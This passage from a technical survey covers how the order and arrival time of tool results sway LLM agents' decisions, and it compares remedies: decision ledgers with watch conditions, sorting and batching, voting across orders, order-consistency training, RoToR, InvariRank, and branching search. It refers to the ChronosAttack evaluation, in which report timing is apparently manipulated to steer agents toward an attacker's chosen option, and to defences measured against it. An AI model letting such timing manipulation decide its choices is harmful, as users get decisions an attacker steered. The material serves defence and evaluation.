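Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026) study this in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*. In one of their fictional cases, an assistant picks a restaurant at lunchtime for that evening, and a later notice announces a power cut in the restaurant's district. Their system keeps a *decision ledger*, which stores each open decision with its alternatives, its evidence and the deadline for changing it. When the model makes a decision, it also writes three to eight *watch conditions*, which describe events that would make its choice wrong. The system uses these to match later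 news to open decisions. Just before the deadline, the model reads the matched news and keeps or changes its choice.

When the models received decisive news about a decision, they changed their choice in 91% to 100% of cases. Leaving good decisions alone was harder. When a reported disruption would be over before the planned activity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept every decision, while Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned all of them.

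The formula that Merimi and colleagues use for accuracy shows how costly such mistakes are. If the model never changes a decision without decisive news, it reduces to:

accuracy = (1 − *π*) × *K* + *π* × *ρ* × *S*

Here *π* is the share of decisions that should change, *K* is the chance that the model keeps a decision that should stand, *ρ* is the chance that the decisive news reaches the decision, and *S* is the chance that the model then changes it. Suppose 10% of decisions should change, *ρ* is 0.92 and *S* is 0.95. An agent that never reopens decisions is right 90% of the time. An agent that reopens them is right 96% of the time if it keeps 97% of the decisions that should stand, but only 85% of the time if it keeps 85% of them. Reopening improves accuracy only if the agent keeps just over 90% or more of the decisions that should stand.

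Watch conditions help because they filter out irrelevant news. In a test where much of the news referred to a decision only indirectly, they delivered 92% of the decisive news, with 20 misleading deliveries. Matching news against all the stored background delivered 100%, but with 89 misleading deliveries. Claude did slightly better with the full background (93.0% against 91.4%), while Ministral 8B did better with watch conditions (61.7% against 54.7%).

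A late tool result is easier to match than news, since the harness knows which call produced it. A watch condition still helps decide whether the result matters. In the supplier example, a favourable audit wouldn't change the choice, so the agent could ask the harness to reopen the decision only if the audit counted clearly against A.

The agents in Async-RBench often handled late reports badly, but they had to revise files and plans, whereas Merimi and colleagues' models only chose between two options. Reopening a decision is therefore more promising for simple choices than for long projects.

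When the harness reopens a decision, it should build a new prompt with all the results in canonical order. If it instead appends the audit to the old conversation, the audit comes last because it was slow, and the model reads its earlier verdict before the audit.

### Voting across orders

The harness can also run the model on the same results in several orders and take a vote among the answers. Each tool still runs only once, but trying every order takes 6 model runs for three results and 120 for five.

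Vashagh's second defence runs the model under all six orders of the three reports, accepts an option only if at least four runs agree, and otherwise abstains. In ten trials of each decision, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never ended up with A. DeepSeek ended up with A in one shipping trial and no cloud trials.

Claude's six votes on the cloud decision split three to three in all ten trials, so the defence always abstained. If Claude had been choosing between the two options at random, about 31% of trials would split evenly, and ten in a row would do so about once in 110,000. The order of the reports was almost certainly deciding the answer, so abstaining was right. The barrier had hidden this dependence on order by producing the same answer every time.

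The two defences also gave very different results for Gemini's shipping decision. With the barrier, Gemini chose A in all 15 runs. With the vote, it chose another partner in eight trials and abstained in two. The order Vashagh fixed for the barrier was apparently one of the few in which Gemini chooses A.

The four-vote rule is fairly lenient. A model that picked between two options by coin toss would still get four or more matching votes in 69% of trials. A five-vote rule lowers this to 22% but leads to more abstentions. Vashagh measured only how often the defences prevented the attacker's choice, not how often they led to the better decision. If a model relies on a bad source in every order, all the votes will go to the wrong option.

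Voting over only the rotations, as in the audit, reduces the number of runs for five results from 120 to 5. But rotations don't show each pair in both orders equally often. In the five rotations of ABCDE, A comes before B four times. Adding the reverse of each rotation corrects this and brings the total to 10 runs.

A majority vote over a few runs can also hide disagreement between them. The two evidence orders that led Claude to different cloud decisions are rotations of each other, so a vote over all three rotations would probably have split two to one. A simple majority would have returned an answer without showing the split. Requiring all three runs to agree would have revealed it.

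Averaging over ten orders also makes models that score documents more stable, though not fully stable. Frohmann and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-4B score search results, kept every document above a cutoff, and measured how much the kept sets overlapped under different random orders. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap was 0.44 with one order per query and 0.71 with the average of ten, which takes ten times as much computation.

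### Making the model less sensitive to order

Developers who can train their own model can reduce order effects without repeated runs. Frohmann and colleagues' method, OC-SFT, shows the model the same documents in two orders during training and penalises it when a document's score changes:

loss = (score − target score)² + *λ* × variance of the score across orders

The first term keeps the scores accurate. Without it, the model could satisfy the second term by giving every document the same score. The weight *λ* sets how much consistency matters.

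After this training, Qwen3-4B reached an overlap of 0.84 with a single order, higher than the untrained model reached with ten orders. The method also made scores more stable than ordinary training did on 12 base models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Granite 4.1 families. GPT-5.4, without special training, ranked documents slightly better but had a lower overlap of 0.71. In a question-answering test, however, changing the order altered the final answer less often with GPT-5.4 (9% of the time) than with the trained Qwen3-4B (12.5%).

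Other methods change how the model processes its input. RoToR, which Yoon, Ahn and colleagues present in *RoToR* (2025), works on existing models without training. It sorts the documents by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, and treats that order as a circle. While the model processes each document, RoToR makes that document appear to come last, so it can draw on all the others. With the audit, price and reviews, the model would work as follows:

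| While processing | The model sees this order |
|---|---|
| Audit | Price, reviews, audit |
| Price | Reviews, audit, price |
| Reviews | Audit, price, reviews |
| The question and the answer | Audit, price, reviews |

None of these orders depends on how the harness arranged the input. In a test with 30 documents, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B varied between 51.5% and 55.6% depending on the position of the useful document. With RoToR, it stayed between 59.0% and 59.5%. An earlier method, PINE, reached about 54% and took much longer, since it computes a new order for each part of the text. A third method, Set-Based Prompting, prevents the model from using one document while it processes another, and accuracy fell to 14%.

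Sorting the results in the harness would also make the prompt independent of arrival order, without changing the model. RoToR also helps the model use the documents better, since sorting alone would probably have left the Llama model near its average of 53%. But the model still reads the sorted list in one direction when it answers, so renaming a source could change the result.

RoToR doesn't always improve accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the same Llama model scored 63.2% with RoToR and 68.3% without it, partly because options such as "none of the above" make sense only in a certain position in the list. Yoon and colleagues recovered the loss by running both versions and using the more confident answer, but this brought back most of the sensitivity to order.

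*One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) presents InvariRank, a method that gives up more in exchange for stability. It scores film and book recommendations while preventing the candidates from influencing each other and giving them all the same position numbers. In one test, agreement between rankings from different input orders rose from 0.89 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, but ranking quality fell from 0.85 to 0.82. The loss could be greater for an agent that needs to compare its sources, because the model can't check the reviews against the audit while it reads them.

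*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (2026) tests a method called ORLF on four models and six input orders, with and without fine-tuning. Removing any of ORLF's three main components made the answers less accurate and less stable.

RoToR, InvariRank and OC-SFT all need access to the model's weights, so a developer who uses Claude or GPT through an interface can't apply them. Such a developer can usually let the model reason for longer instead. Li, Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied less with position when it reasoned at length before answering. In 38% of the cases where reasoning helped, the model had otherwise failed to reconcile conflicting documents. They describe reasoning models as almost immune to position bias, but slower and more computationally demanding. Their tests don't include close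 decisions like those in ChronosAttack, so a developer should still test the agent with its usual reasoning setting.

### Keeping an early result from steering the search

Batching helps here too, because an agent that receives the price and the audit together can't choose its next search based on the price alone. But later searches can still follow a misleading lead. The simplest safeguard is a coverage rule, under which the harness rejects a final answer until every required source has returned a result or a marker. The rule should name the sources, since an agent can make ten calls that all concern supplier A's prices.

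The check has to run outside the model's prompt. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, point out that a prompt can't do anything once the agent has stopped. They built a separate program that asks a second model to judge a research agent's work at each decision point and restarts the agent if it has stopped too soon. In one run, the program sent the agent back to try combinations it had skipped, but the extra search didn't lead to a better answer. In another, it kept the agent from finishing with a gain too small to distinguish from noise. This evidence comes from a few individual runs. The harness tested in CAVEAT's simulated shops provides stronger evidence, since most of its improvement came from checking whether the agent had searched enough.

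Coverage doesn't ensure that the agent weighs the evidence well, as GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in Xiao and Yu's test showed.

A more thorough approach is to explore several leads separately and compare them at the end. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, traced about 78% of failures on the BrowseComp benchmark to a poor choice of direction early in the search. Their system, HypoSearch, has four steps:

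1. A model judges whether the next step is clear or several directions are plausible. If it is clear, the agent continues as usual.
2. Otherwise, a model proposes up to five different starting points.
3. A separate agent explores each one with a limited budget, without seeing what the others find. It reports its evidence, any contradictions and what remains uncertain.
4. A final model compares the reports and either answers or proposes new starting points. Its instructions tell it not to rely on a majority vote, because several branches can repeat the same mistake.

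The table shows accuracy on BC-small, a small version of BrowseComp. Voting takes the most common answer from five independent searches, and best-of-five takes the answer with the highest stated confidence.

| Model | One search | Voting | Best of five | HypoSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K25 | 58.3% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.3% | 61.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

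HypoSearch gains 8 to 13 points over a single search, but running five ordinary searches achieves most of that gain. These scores are all consistent with a test of 60 questions, in which case HypoSearch would have beaten the best alternative by one question with each model. It has a clearer advantage in tool calls, making about 35% fewer than voting did with Kimi-K25.

Branching still takes more tool calls and time than a single search. In a separate comparison with Kimi-K25, HypoSearch made 139 tool calls per question and took 294 seconds, while a single search made 42 calls and took 238 seconds. Skipping the first step and branching on every question used more calls and lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 63.3%.

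Zhou and colleagues did not vary tool speed, so the claim that separate branches reduce the effect of timing is an inference. Separate branches should keep a price result that arrives early from shaping the search for audits. But the final model also reads the branches' reports in some order, and if the harness forwarded each report when its branch finished, tool speed would again set that order. The reports need batching and sorting like any other results.

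### The limits of instructions

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to ignore timing. ChronosAttack's prompt did this, but delays still changed many of the models' choices. Vashagh didn't run the test without the instruction, so it's unclear whether the instruction reduced the effect.

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) compares different prompts on a task where three models read 2,000 labelled items and had to name the most common label. Reminding them to consider every item made little difference. Suggesting that they count in groups and add up the totals helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite overall, but the effect varied with the order of the items. When the models wrote their own instructions, all three became less accurate.

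Zeng and colleagues instructed the main agent to rebuild the rest of its plan from the current state of the task after each report it received while working. The score for handling reports rose from 39.7 to 42.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 31.1 to 34.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 19.2 to 21.9 for Gemini 3 Flash High. The agents also made 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. They don't report whether the agents actually rebuilt their plans, so the gains may be small because the agents ignored the instruction or because rebuilding doesn't help much.

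Instructions work better when they ask for a specific action. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for contrary evidence, four models regained much of the accuracy they had lost to a wrong suggestion, but a fifth got worse. If an action is essential, the harness should check that the agent has taken it.

### Choosing a remedy

Many agents need more than one of these remedies, and the developer should repeat the audit after each change.

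| Agent and problem | Remedy | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes parallel calls, and the harness lists results as they finish | Sort the results before writing the prompt | Almost none | Constant position bias |
| Reads each result as it arrives | Batch the results, with a deadline and markers | Waits for the slowest source | Important sources miss the deadline |
| Makes important choices between close options | Vote across orders and abstain if the runs disagree | Six model runs for three results, ten for a balanced sample of five | Errors that occur in every order |
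| Scores documents with a model the developer can train | Train for consistency across orders | Training data and a training run | Scores near the cutoff still change |
| Follows the first lead it finds | Require certain sources, or explore separate branches | About three times as many tool calls for branches | Reads the right evidence but weighs it badly |
| Must answer before all results are in | Give a provisional answer and reopen it if a late result matters | Tracking late calls, and another model run | Abandons good decisions, or learns too late to change them |
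| Uses stored results | Show the data's age and refresh old results | Slower, more frequent calls | Sources that don't report when they produced the data |
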